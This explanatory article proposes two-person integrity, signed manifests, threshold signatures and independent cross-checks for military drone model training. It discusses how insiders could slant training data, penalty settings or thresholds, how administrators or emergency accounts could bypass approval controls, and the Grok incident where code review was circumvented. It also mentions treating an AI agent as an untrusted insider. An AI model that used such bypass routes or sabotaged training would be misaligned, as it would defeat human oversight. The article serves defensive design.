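# Separation of duties and two-person integrity in military AI model training

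## The two-person rule and the steps that set a military model's behavior

A two-person rule is a security procedure that forbids anyone to handle certain material or take certain actions alone. The United States armed forces apply such rules to nuclear weapons and to the keys that encrypt military messages. The rules guard mainly against insiders, whose clearances and training could let them do great damage unobserved.

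Military AI models pose a similar problem. Training a model to pick out vehicles in drone video sets its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its outputs. Several people can influence that training, and one person's change may reach every drone in a force. It is unclear whether rules written for warheads and keys could stop a single engineer, officer or official from making such a change, and much depends on what exactly the rules require.

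### The two-person concept

The Air Force calls its nuclear rule the two-person concept. The rule is set out in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), an instruction issued in March 2020 and changed in April 2022. That edition was still in force in March 2024, when the Air Force amended the supplement for its units in Europe and Africa, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2023). The 2020 instruction replaced several older ones, including *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), and its stated purpose is more modest. In 2013 the aim was to prevent anyone acting alone from doing anything wrong or unauthorized to a weapon. The aim now is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act, which is probably closer to what two people keeping watch can achieve.

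Units mark out no-lone zones, where at least two authorized people must be present during any operation or task. The guard who controls entry does not count as one of the two. Anyone who does not qualify for a team may enter only to do a specific task, and only with a full team as escort.

To qualify, a person needs the commander's authorization and must meet five conditions, which a supervisor verifies. The person must be certified under a reliability program, know the task's safety and security requirements, have finished the relevant training, and be assigned to that particular task. The fifth condition, which matters most for AI, is that each member must be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure." The Department of Defense's *DoD General Nuclear Weapon System Safety Rules* (1996) already included this requirement and tied it to the task being performed, so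 a second person who knows missiles in general but not the specific procedure would not qualify.

It is a violation for a lone individual in a no-lone zone to have the chance to tamper with a weapon, even if no harm follows, and anyone who detects it must report it. No report is needed when a team member drops out of sight for a moment where no harm is possible. Teams may depart from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of the weapon, but a war exercise does not count as an emergency.

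The Department of Defense's manual on screening people for nuclear duties, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), applies the same idea when it grades jobs partly by whether their holders could do harm that a watcher would miss. It defines "access" as the opportunity to tamper with or modify a weapon or a critical component. Under this definition, someone watched by certified colleagues who could spot an unauthorized action does not have access. "Technical knowledge" is knowledge that would let a person deliberately do something to a weapon that "could go undetected during normal monitoring or operations" and that could set the weapon off, disable it or make it work less well. Jobs that combine access with technical knowledge fall into the more sensitive of the program's two categories, and jobs with access alone fall into the less sensitive one.

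The logic of the two-person rule is not limited to bombs. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* covers "a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset" and leaves the assets to be specified in the Department's order.

### Two-person integrity and the Walker case

The equivalent rule for cryptographic keys is two-person integrity. *Two-Person Integrity*, a passage from a training text for Navy radio operators, explains that two authorized people must be present whenever anyone handles the material. The safe has two combination locks, and the equipment has two locking devices and a physical barrier. Nobody may hold both combinations, gain access alone in any other way, or have sole possession of the material.

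Two-person integrity for cryptographic keys is meant to stop someone from obtaining the key, so it relies mostly on locks and the presence of a second person, who needs to understand little about the work. The nuclear two-person rule also has to prevent a wrong act during legitimate work on a warhead, so the second person must know how that work should be done. Model weights face both risks, since a thief can copy them and an insider can alter them.

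John Walker's espionage showed the danger of giving one person sole custody of cryptographic keys. According to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*, Walker, a Navy communications specialist, sold cryptographic material to the Soviet Union from at least 1967 until he retired in 1976. His friend Jerry Whitworth, who did the same kind of work, continued to supply material after that, and Walker passed it to the Soviets. The FBI arrested the ring in 1985. Johnson (1999), in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, describes a very simple method. The person responsible for a key had seventy-two hours to destroy it after it expired, and Walker, who had that responsibility, copied the key cards before destroying them.

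John Walker copied classified material and left the originals in place, so no inventory could have caught him. Heath (2005) studied the Navy's system for sending orders to ships in a master's thesis at the Army's staff college, *An Analysis of the Systemic Security Weaknesses*, and concluded that its auditing methods could not detect illicit copying even in theory. Heath also found that the investigations used to screen personnel were cursory, often late and based largely on hunches.

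The Walker case prompted the military to enforce and extend a two-person practice that the services already had on paper. After the arrests, the Pentagon set up the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices. Its report, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), noted that the destruction of top secret material required a certificate signed by two witnesses, and that many parts of the Department neither followed nor enforced this rule. The Navy first responded by promising to strictly enforce its existing rule that two people be present when secret documents were destroyed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage*. The commission wanted to go further. It listed the presence of two people as one way to control the copying of classified material, and it recommended that, subject to waivers, nobody work alone where top secret material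 was in use or in storage. The case also led to a decision in 1988 to emphasize two-person control of keys.

### Presence, approval and separation of duties

People often use "two-person rule" for three different arrangements, and proposals for AI go wrong when they mix them up.

Presence means that two people are in the same place while the work happens, each watching the other. The no-lone zone is the standard example.

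Joint approval means a change takes effect only after two or more authorized people have each approved it. They need not be in the same room or see the work being done. In the reliability program, for example, a certifying official acting alone can suspend someone from nuclear duties, but revoking the person's certification requires both that official's determination and the approval of a higher-level reviewing official.

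Separation of duties means dividing a process so that no one person can carry out all the steps needed to cause harm. In bookkeeping, for example, the clerk who approves a payment does not also write the check. The nuclear rules also require it. Under the 2013 Air Force instruction, the people who stored and accounted for tamper seals could not install them. Otherwise, someone could break a seal, do the damage and fit a new one. The current instruction also divides knowledge for some missile-site maintenance, where two locks secure a door and no team member may know both combinations.

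A force can have two-person presence, two-person approval or separation of duties without having the other two. Two people can be present for a change that neither has the authority to stop, and two officials can approve a change that neither has examined. Separating duties makes it harder for one person to do everything, but each person may still work alone, with nobody checking the individual steps or the whole process. Heath found a version of this problem in the Navy's system, where many organizations shared responsibility for security and gaps opened up between them.

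### Who can change a drone model's behavior

Suppose a force flies surveillance drones with a model that labels vehicles in the video as military trucks, civilian trucks or something else. The model was trained on images from one region, and it starts making mistakes when the force moves to another region with different soil, light and trucks. To correct this, the force can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, in this case thousands of new images. The training pipeline is the series of steps from collecting those images to running the new model on the drones.

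The collector acts first, deciding which flights supply the images, at what hours and over what places. If most of the white pickups in the new set come from flights over enemy depots, the model will tend to mark white pickups as military, wherever they are. The selection alone can cause this slant, even if every image is genuine and every label is correct.

A labeler then draws a box around each vehicle and assigns it a class. Most cases are easy. The hard ones, such as a flatbed with a covered load, depend on a written guide and on the labeler's habits, and training teaches the model to reproduce those habits. Whoever writes the guide has more influence than any single labeler, because one sentence about covered loads may determine thousands of labels.

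The engineer runs the training, and has the most ways to shape the result. The engineer chooses the starting model, the images to leave out, the number of passes through the data, and which of several saved versions goes forward. The settings include penalties for different kinds of error, and here a little arithmetic shows how much one number can do. Let *p* be the probability, given the picture, that a vehicle is military. If the engineer makes a missed military truck count four times as much as a false alarm, training pushes the model toward marking a vehicle as military whenever

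4*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, whenever *p* > 1/5.

With equal penalties, the dividing line would be 1/2. The engineer changed one figure in a settings file, and the model went from marking vehicles that are probably military to also marking many that probably are not. Both settings may be defensible, because a commander worried about ambush might want the lower line and one operating near a market town might not. The engineer has still changed the model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do across situations, without altering any images.

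A tester decides what counts as good enough, without altering the weights. If only ten of the 500 vehicles in a test set are civilian trucks, a model that gets all ten wrong and everything else right scores 98 percent. If the engineer uses the same test to choose among saved versions of the model, the tester's selection of images also influences which weights the engineer keeps.

The next step is release, the decision that a particular set of weights may be used in operations. The release official can refuse or attach limits, such as allowing the model to cue a human analyst but not to steer a weapon. In practice, this official works from a summary of the earlier steps, so a sound decision depends on what the tester measured and wrote down.

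The deployer loads the approved weights onto the drones, and the model's behavior can still change at this step. The model attaches a confidence score to each box, and somebody sets the minimum score a box needs to appear on the screen. Lowering that threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 shows the operator more boxes, including more wrong ones. The deployer may also compress the model to fit a small onboard computer, which alters the weights slightly after the test. The deployer may also load last month's version by mistake.

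Six roles can each change which trucks the drone marks as military. The tester and the release official look like natural checks on the others, but one person can hold several roles. On a small team under pressure, one engineer might choose the images, fix doubtful labels, run the training and pick the test set. Separation of duties would forbid some of those combinations, but it would not show whether the work passed from one step to the next was sound.

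### Where the comparison with keys and warheads breaks down

Some of the older practice carries over easily. A finished set of weights is a file, and a force can guard it much as it guards a cryptographic key, with two custodians, divided credentials and no one holding it alone. That would address secret copying, the crime Walker committed.

Changes to a model's behavior are harder to guard against because there is no single object to watch. A warhead's critical parts stay the same between authorized tasks, and anyone who knows where to look can see a broken seal. By contrast, different people shape a model's behavior over weeks or months, through thousands of choices about images, labels, penalties and thresholds. Nearly all of these choices are ordinary work, but some shift the model in ways nobody intended, and a harmful one can look like any other.

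This makes it harder to meet the central condition of the nuclear rule, that each person can promptly detect a wrong act. The reliability program treats a job as especially sensitive if the person in it could do something that normal monitoring would miss. In a training pipeline, that may describe almost anyone with permission to edit the data. Two technicians at a missile silo can both see that a seal is broken, while two engineers at a fine-tuning run see an error figure fall on a screen, and it is disputed how much the second engineer could learn about the resulting model by looking harder.

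## The case for machine-enforced joint approval of every training change

In May 2025 someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the software places ahead of every conversation. The edit took effect at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, and Grok began answering questions on unrelated subjects with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the edit unauthorized and admitted that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented," in a statement reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company did not name the person or explain how it happened. It had also blamed an unauthorized modification for an incident that February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes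 after racist responses* (2025).

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts so that outsiders could comment on every change, to staff a monitoring team around the clock, and to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. Only the added checks would stop a bad edit before it took effect. xAI already had a review rule, but an edit could evidently go live without the review.

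Supporters of machine-enforced joint approval argue that no dataset edit, training job or weight release should go ahead unless a machine has verified that two authorized people approved that exact change. A drone force has more reason to want this than a chatbot company does. Grok's prompt was in plain English that people could read, and users noticed its strange answers almost at once. A vision model has no such text to check, and a small shift in how it tells military trucks from civilian ones could go unnoticed for months. If people are likely to miss the harm afterwards, it is best to stop a bad change before it enters the pipeline.

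The rule covers every change because an insider can exploit exceptions. If small or urgent edits need only one approval, they can avoid the second by calling a large edit urgent or splitting it into small ones.

### Proposals and current practice

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, come close to the full proposal. They recommend "multi-party authorization" for modifying a training dataset, updating the algorithms that filter out bad data, and putting a model into production. They include filters because someone who weakens one can let corrupted data through without touching the dataset. For deployment, they also want an independent check that the running model matches an authorized checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). A log should record who approved the model, which tests it went through and how they intended it to behave.

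They judge that private data for later stages of training, such as fine-tuning, probably gets less vetting than public data, even though an insider is well placed to tamper with it. A drone force that adapts its model to a new region is working at that stage. The full version of the view also applies the joint-approval rule to the training job itself, because the settings alone can change a model's disposition.

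*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research institute RAND, recommends joint approval as a protection against theft. It describes five security levels, each meant to hold off a more capable attacker than the last. At the third level, at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, such as code that can reach the weights. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass this rule through a "force submit" button, by opening the files directly or through a software flaw. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights, and no more than 20 people should be able to make one.

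The fourth level adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that controls access to the weights. Without the delay, an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight. At the fifth level, nobody may interact with the system alone, which is the no-lone zone applied to a data center.

RAND's measures only partly fit a military pipeline, because the report is about keeping weights secret and says system integrity is not its focus. An engineer who uses the approved interface to fine-tune a model on slanted labels copies no weights and would pass most of these checks.

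The engineers who train a model need to use its weights every day, and asking a colleague for permission each time would be unworkable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind hopes to limit the number of people who can "unilaterally access model weights" by building interfaces that support ordinary training work, then hardening them against abuse. An engineer could then run a training job without being able to open the weights file. The paper also proposes treating the AI system itself as an untrusted insider. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that writes training code might submit a job but should not count as one of the job's two approvers.

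Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has argued for the broad rule but described a narrower practice. Its *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for "two-party control" of all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced models. According to Anthropic's May 2025 report on its security measures, an employee who wants access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization, and the permission expires automatically. For code that touches the weights or the security systems, the company requires cryptographic signatures on every change and additional reviews on some. Claude helps review routine changes.

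The same report places "sophisticated insiders" out of scope. Anthropic defines these as people who have standing access to the systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. In a military pipeline, that definition includes the training engineer, the person whom joint approval most needs to restrain. Anthropic also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work still to do. A leading developer thus uses two-party control over who can reach the weights, but that is some way short of requiring two approvals for every training job.

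### An enforced training job, step by step

Suppose the drone force wants to fine-tune its vehicle model on images from a new region and has built a pipeline that enforces joint approval throughout.

The engineer begins by writing a manifest, a short file that lists every input to the job: the base weights, the labeled images, the training code and the settings. The manifest identifies each item by its hash, a fixed-length number calculated from the item's contents. Changing a single label among thousands changes the hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A one-page manifest can therefore identify the exact contents of terabytes of data.

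Two approvers examine the items and sign the manifest. A digital signature is a number calculated from the document and a private key that only the signer holds, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The approvers' own devices should calculate the hashes from the files they examined. Otherwise, a compromised screen could show them one dataset while they sign for another. The force must also decide whether the engineer's signature counts as one of the two, because if it does, only one other person has examined the job.

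The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to the training computers, checks both signatures against a list of authorized approvers. It then recalculates the hashes and rejects the job if any have changed. If the engineer raises the penalty for missed military trucks from 1 to 4 after the approvers have signed, the settings file has a new hash and the job does not start.

An engineer might try to avoid the scheduler by running the job on another computer, so the force keeps the training data encrypted. It stores the decryption key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys only under fixed rules. The module releases the key only after it has checked the signatures itself and the training computer has proved that it is running the approved software. Someone who already has an unencrypted copy of the images, as the collector might, could still train on them, but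 the resulting weights would lack the approvals for release.

When training ends, the pipeline calculates the hash of the new weights and adds it to the provenance record, which lists the data, code, settings and people that produced them. This hash is the weakest part of the record. As Banerjee and Aarne point out, the weights change constantly during training, so there is no stable hash to check them against. Training is also usually not exactly repeatable, so an inspector who reruns the job may get slightly different weights. The inspector therefore cannot expect the hashes to match, and has to trust the computer that recorded the original.

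They suggest research into exactly repeatable training. They also discuss saving a snapshot at every step, but expect this to create major storage problems. The storage needed depends heavily on the size of the model. A vehicle detector with 50 million weights, at four bytes each, takes up 200 megabytes, so saving its weights at each of 10,000 steps would take 2 terabytes, which fits on a single disk. For a language model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, the same number of snapshots would take 20,000 terabytes. A force that uses small, specialized models could probably run a check that is impractical for the largest AI companies.

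Release requires a second quorum, preferably of different people. They sign a statement that gives the hash of the new weights, the test results and any limits on use, and the software on each drone accepts only weights with a valid statement. Compressing the model to fit the drone's computer changes its hash, so the force has to compress the model before testing it. The statement also has to include the confidence threshold. Otherwise the deployer could change what the operator sees without anyone else's approval. Older weights also have valid statements, so the drones need a rule against loading a version older than the current one.

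With all these controls in place, one person could not load altered weights onto a drone through the normal process. However, the signatures show only that two people approved a particular set of files.

### Sharing a key among several people

The scheme depends on the key that unlocks the training data. The modules that store this key can fail, so the force needs a backup of it, but anyone who holds the whole backup can bypass the two-person rule. Secret sharing solves this by splitting the key into pieces, so that a set number of people can rebuild it together and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

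A two-of-three example needs only a straight line. Let the secret be 5, and do all the arithmetic modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so that 20 becomes 3. Pick a random slope, here 3, and form the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x.

The three holders receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. The secret is the value at x = 0.

Any two points determine a line. If the first and third holders meet, they can calculate the slope, (14 − 8)/(3 − 1) = 3, and subtract it from 8 to get the secret, 5. The first holder alone cannot rule out any answer. If the secret were 10, the slope would have to be 15, because 10 + 15 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each possible secret from 0 to 16 matches exactly one slope, and since the slope was chosen at random, all are equally likely. Real systems use numbers dozens of digits long. A rule that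 needs three holders uses a parabola, because three points determine a parabola.

Secret sharing has a drawback for everyday approvals because the holders must reassemble the full key on one computer to use it. Whoever controls that computer can keep a copy and later use it without the other holders.

Threshold signatures avoid this because the holders use their shares without ever combining them. In a toy version with the same numbers, suppose a signature is the secret key times a number that stands for the manifest, say 4. The correct signature is 5 × 4 = 20, which becomes 3. Each holder multiplies their share by 4 and by a public number that depends on which holders are taking part. For the first and third holders, those public numbers are 10 and 8.

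First holder: 10 × 8 × 4 = 320, which leaves 14.

Third holder: 8 × 14 × 4 = 448, which leaves 6.

The two results add up to 20, which again becomes 3. The holders have produced the correct signature without the key, 5, appearing on any computer. This toy scheme would be useless in practice, since anyone could divide the signature by 4 and recover the key. Real schemes run similar sums through functions that nobody knows how to reverse. The holders can also generate their shares jointly, so no one knows the full key even at the start.

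Secret sharing is good for a backup that people hope never to use, while threshold signatures suit routine approvals because each signature is valid for only one manifest. But many threshold schemes produce the same signature no matter which holders took part. A force that wants to hold particular people responsible must therefore record their names separately or, more simply, have the scheduler check for two ordinary signatures.

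### How many approvers to name

A quorum that is hard to assemble will hold up work, and one that is easy to assemble gives an insider more possible accomplices. Suppose each approver is reachable 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. A two-of-two rule works only when both are reachable:

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or 81 percent of the time.

A two-of-three rule works when all three are reachable or when exactly one is missing:

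0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, or 97.2 percent.

The same formula gives the risk of corruption. The table uses an illustrative one in 100 chance that each approver is compromised.

| Rule | Quorum reachable | Chance that enough approvers are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 90% | 1 in 100 |
| Two of two | 81% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two of three | 97.2% | about 1 in 3,400 |
| Three of five | 99.1% | about 1 in 100,000 |

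Adding a third approver to a two-person rule, so that any two of the three can approve a change, makes the rule far more dependable but roughly triples the risk of collusion, because three pairs could collude instead of one. Requiring approval from three of five people does better on both counts, but the force must find five people who understand the work and use three people's time on every job.

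Delays also add up over a pipeline. If a dataset edit, a training job and a release each need a fresh quorum, all three quorums are available at the first attempt 53 percent of the time under a two-of-two rule and 92 percent under two-of-three. These figures assume that approvers are independent, but two officers in the same unit may be away, or under pressure from the same commander, at the same time.

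### What existing standards require

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog of safeguards from the US federal standards agency NIST, calls this kind of rule dual authorization, "also known as two-person control." It describes a mechanism in which two authorized people must approve a chosen command before it runs. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. It also tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals where public safety depends on an immediate response.

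Another NIST control applies the idea to system changes and is closer to the nuclear rule. Its text, in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, calls for two qualified people with the expertise to judge whether a proposed change correctly implements an approved one. For a fine-tuning run, they would confirm that the job uses the approved data and settings, but would not have to predict how the model will behave afterwards.

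Agencies can also leave this control out. NIST groups its safeguards into baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and the list at myctrl.tools does not include dual authorization for changes in any of them. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists separation of duties in the moderate and high baselines. A military program could therefore meet the high baseline by giving the engineer and the tester different permissions, without requiring two people to approve the same change.

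The software industry traces finished programs back to their source using standards such as SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). In its 2023 post, Anthropic argued that such standards carry over easily to models, because producing and deploying a model is "almost identical" to building and deploying software. That is true of the chain of custody, and the signed manifest is essentially the same idea. But RAND cautioned in 2024 that SLSA covered where a build came from and did not rule out tampering with the source code or malicious code from the supplier. This gap matters more for a model because its behavior comes largely from its data. Even a flawless record that the weights came from the approved images doesn't show whether those images should have been approved.

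### Administrators and emergency overrides

The administrators of a machine that checks approvals can add names to the list of approvers, replace a lost key or update the scheduler's software. An administrator who can enroll two accounts can supply both signatures, and one who can edit the scheduler can bypass the signature check. Joint approval therefore shifts the lone-insider problem from a large group of engineers to a small group of administrators. This is an improvement, because a force can watch five administrators more closely than 200 engineers, but each administrator becomes a more valuable target. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that powerful AI tools inside a company increase the damage a malicious insider can do.

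The obvious remedy is to require two approvals for any change to the list of approvers or to the scheduler as well. RAND's 24-hour delay would suit these changes because they are rare and seldom urgent. NIST's separation of duties would keep the people who manage access from also managing the audit records. Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces another control, from an older edition of the catalog, that requires two people to approve moving or deleting those records.

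Another remedy is to have no central list of approvers. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes an approach for institutions that train a shared model together while each keeps its own data. Every site has to run code that others wrote, so publishers and reviewers sign the code, a hub distributes it with the signatures attached, and each site decides whose signatures to trust. The paper objects to a single central reviewer because it creates both a bottleneck and a single point of trust. In a military version, the training center and the drone units could keep separate lists of approvers, so an administrator who corrupted one list would still have to get changes past the other.

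Security controls are harder to enforce on senior people. Banerjee and Aarne note that executives often have authority to override these controls, can present unusual access as a business need and may influence the reviews meant to check them. A commander has at least as much power over subordinates. RAND's fourth level includes two measures against this, neither of which a machine can enforce. The security team can veto decisions that weaken security, and employees are told how to alert outsiders such as the FBI if they suspect illegitimate access involving a senior official.

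Emergency access is the last large way around joint approval. Experts told RAND that even well-defended systems often give a few people "break glass" access, sometimes including every relevant encryption key, for emergencies or for legal and administrative work. NIST accepts that emergency accounts may bypass normal authorization, and has a control that disables them automatically after a set time. It treats "accounts of last resort" separately, and these stay available indefinitely. At its fifth security level, RAND would allow no way around a lost key, even if that meant losing the data forever, and would not relax the security rules even while the system is down.

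Few commanders would accept a joint-approval rule with no emergency exception in wartime, and even the nuclear two-person rule allows departures in an emergency. A force could limit the exception by letting a single officer switch a model off or return to the last released version, while still requiring a full quorum for any new weights. This would deal with a model that suddenly starts marking ambulances as military trucks. It would not help a unit that needs a retrained model the same night, so the force would also have to keep enough approvers on call.

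## The case for an independent organization that repeats the check

Two people who approve a training job may both rely on one person's evidence. The engineer requesting approval has usually chosen the images, picked the settings and written up the test results. An approver who reads that write-up and signs has confirmed little more than that it looks reasonable.

Supporters of an independent check argue that the second party needs its own staff, tools and evidence. Suppose the developer's tests miss one harmful change in ten. A reviewer who reruns those tests will miss the same changes, so one in ten still gets through. If a separate team used equally good tests whose misses were independent of the developer's, only one in 100 would get past both.

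The US Air Force already works this way with the software in its nuclear weapon systems. The rules are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), usually called DAFMAN 91-119. The Air Force changed the manual in August 2022 and has since been working on a new edition. According to Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, the Air Force Safety Center brought together more than 80 specialists for a three-day rewrite. The session took place in June 2025 and the new edition was likely to be published late that year, according to a photo caption in Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025). In July 2026, the Air Force's publications site still carried the 2020 edition with the 2022 change.

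### Critical signals

The manual focuses on critical signals, the messages that ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe again. Each starts with "human intent," meaning an authorized person's action, and ends with an effect on the weapon. Separate signals authorize the use of a warhead, prearm it, arm it, and launch the missile or release the bomb. The safing command puts the weapon into a state in which even the final step would not cause a nuclear explosion.

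Software counts as nuclear critical if it can start or alter one of these signals, or block a safing command. A component that passes along an encrypted signal it cannot read does not count, because it cannot meaningfully change the message. The program office, the team responsible for the weapon system, has to trace every signal from the person's action to the weapon and list what each component on the route could do to it.

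The manual generally treats a weapon that fails to launch when ordered as unreliable rather than unsafe, but a weapon that stays armed after the operator withdraws consent is unsafe. Designers therefore have a safe state to fall back on when something goes wrong. A model that labels vehicles has no such state, because labeling none of them as military protects civilians but may hide an ambush.

### Three levels of verification

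The Safety Center decides how thorough a check each piece of software needs. The lightest level is regression testing, in which the developer reruns its own tests after a change to confirm that critical signals still work correctly. This is acceptable only if the change does not modify the nuclear critical code and the Safety Center has judged that it is unlikely to affect that code.

The middle level is the Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE), in which an independent organization confirms that the software meets its safety requirements. The organization may use the developer's test procedures, but it may not give the developer improved versions of them.

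The Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) adds a search for sabotage, while NSATE treats any fault as an honest mistake. Because a fault could be deliberate, NSCCA checkers must write their own tests, look for anything the software does beyond its authorized functions, and protect their own work from tampering.

| Level | Who does it | Typical software |
|---|---|---|
| Regression testing | The developer | Updated software that exchanges data with nuclear critical software but does not itself affect a critical signal |
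| NSATE | An independent organization | Software that carries targeting data, supplies navigation information or tests weapon components |
| NSCCA | An independent organization that also looks for sabotage | Software that starts, validates or can alter a critical signal, and anything that shares its memory |

Moving a program to a different processor or rebuilding it with different tools requires repeating the same level of check, even if nobody has changed the code. A drone force would need a similar rule for a model that it compresses to fit a new onboard computer.

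Small changes can also add up. If the Safety Center decides that a combination of changes to uncertified components could affect a critical signal, it can call for regression testing, even when the changes are spread over several releases. Where a program updates its less critical software continuously, the Center can order an NSATE or NSCCA of unchanged nuclear critical software because so much of the software around it has changed. The same reasoning applies to a vehicle model that a force has fine-tuned ten times. Each round may have looked minor, but the tenth version may behave quite differently from the last one that anyone examined in full.

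### What independence means

For both NSATE and NSCCA, the checking organization must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. The two cannot belong to the same company or government organization. If both are in government, their chains of command may meet only at the director of an agency or the commander of a major command (one of the Air Force's largest divisions).

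The checkers also assemble their own tools. The developer supplies only what they need to duplicate its working environment, and they get everything else from the original source. The developer must buy its compilers without revealing what they are for, so that a toolmaker cannot tamper with a product it knows will be used for a nuclear weapon.

Test methods stay secret from the developer. Every checker signs a nondisclosure agreement, and error reports should not let the developer work out which test found the fault. The developer may not hire a former checker onto the program for three years or the length of the last release cycle, whichever is longer, although a contractor may employ that person on other work. This cooling-off rule stops a checker from taking the tests to the developer, but it would not stop an engineer from joining the checkers and reviewing his or her own code.

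As the last step of the check, the organization should itself compile the program from the source code and compare the result, bit for bit, with the file the developer delivered. A match shows that the delivered program came from the code the checkers examined.

The program office picks the checking organization, which is a weak point because the office wants the weapon delivered on time. However, the Safety Center has to approve the choice, and the checkers send their final report straight to the Center. They must also report any fault that looks like deliberate sabotage directly to the Center.

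The United States separates the parties further for warheads. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program*, an order approved in August 2026, provides for "dual-Agency judgment and responsibility" over safety, security and control of use. The department shares this work with the Pentagon, and the president is their only common superior.

### Why it is harder to prove that software never does something

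One successful test can show that a missile launches after it receives the right codes, but to show that it never launches without them, a tester would have to rule out every other input. A single 64-bit command word has about 18 billion billion possible values, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years.

Sampling is of limited help when the allowed failure rate is very low. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a tester to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 0.05, which requires about 3/*p* trials without a failure. Showing that a system makes fewer than one error in 10,000 images would therefore take about 30,000 images with no errors. The Department of Energy's order allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a premature nuclear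 detonation over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, so the same method would require about 3 billion lifetimes without a premature detonation.

These calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use. A saboteur can make a model fail only in conditions the testers are unlikely to try, and then even a very large random sample may not reveal the sabotage.

With ordinary software, reading the code solves much of this problem. An analyst finds every instruction that can send the launch command. If there is only one, and the program always checks the authorization codes before reaching it, no input can bypass the check, so the analyst doesn't need to test every input. This argument fails if another program can overwrite the same memory, so anything that shares memory with nuclear critical software also gets an NSCCA. The manual makes the code easier to analyze by banning unused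 code and requiring the lowest-level components that send critical signals to do nothing else.

Even so, the work is slow and expensive. In a research proposal reproduced by Inknowvation, a small company called Analytic Design Laboratories said that engineers conventionally call "must never" requirements untestable. It also said that NSCCA once covered a whole program, but budget cuts reduced it to the changed code and its immediate effects, and analysts missed problems as a result. The company was seeking money for tools to automate the work, so it had reason to stress the difficulty.

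### Applying the check to a drone model

An independent laboratory could check a retrained vehicle model in much the same way. It would belong to a different company from the developer and answer to a different commander. It would collect its own video of the new region, hire its own labelers and run the model on the type of computer the drones carry. If most of the developer's images of white pickups came from flights over enemy depots, testing the model on the laboratory's footage of pickups in market towns would probably reveal the bias. A second engineer who reviewed only the developer's images might never notice it.

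Keeping the tests secret would be harder than it is for missile code, because the developer needs to know roughly what a model gets wrong in order to fix it. Once the laboratory reports that the model confuses covered flatbeds at dusk, the developer can add such images to the training data, and the old test becomes a poor measure of how the model handles surprises. The laboratory would have to keep collecting new images.

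The biggest obstacle is the requirement that all source code, including machine-generated code, be "intelligible and easily audited." The manual covers data files and external parameters that affect a weapon's actions, so it presumably covers weights too. But a reader cannot follow 50 million weights as a series of steps. No single instruction marks a truck as military, because every label results from millions of multiplications.

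The training code is short and readable, but reading it reveals very little about which trucks the model will mark, because most of that comes from the images and labels. This weakens the argument, which a defender of the method might make, that the training code is the real source code and the weights are only its compiled form. Researchers can prove narrow facts about a network, for instance that slightly changing the pixels of one particular image will not change its label. To prove that a model never marks a civilian truck as military, they would first need to define a civilian truck in terms of pixels. Nobody can do that, which is why the force trained a model.

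The rebuild also loses much of its value. Training is seldom exactly repeatable, so the laboratory could not use the rebuild to show that the delivered weights came from the approved images.

A drone model would comply more easily with paragraph 8.4, which forbids software that can modify its own instructions or those of another application. A finished model applies the same weights to every image, and the force can store them in read-only memory. If a model kept learning in flight, its weights might count as data rather than instructions, but within hours the drone would be using a version that nobody had checked. An AI agent that could rewrite the drone's programs would clearly break the rule.

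The manual's second attachment limits frequent retraining through its rules on continuous delivery, the practice of releasing each update as soon as it passes automated tests. The Air Force bans continuous delivery for any software that needs an NSATE or NSCCA, because it would bypass the independent organization. Other software in the same weapon system may be updated this way if the designers isolate it on a separate processor or in a strictly separated part of memory. The nuclear critical software may send status information to the isolated software but must not accept data or commands from it. For the isolated software, the developer runs automated regression tests on every release, and the independent organization reviews the design and the release process.

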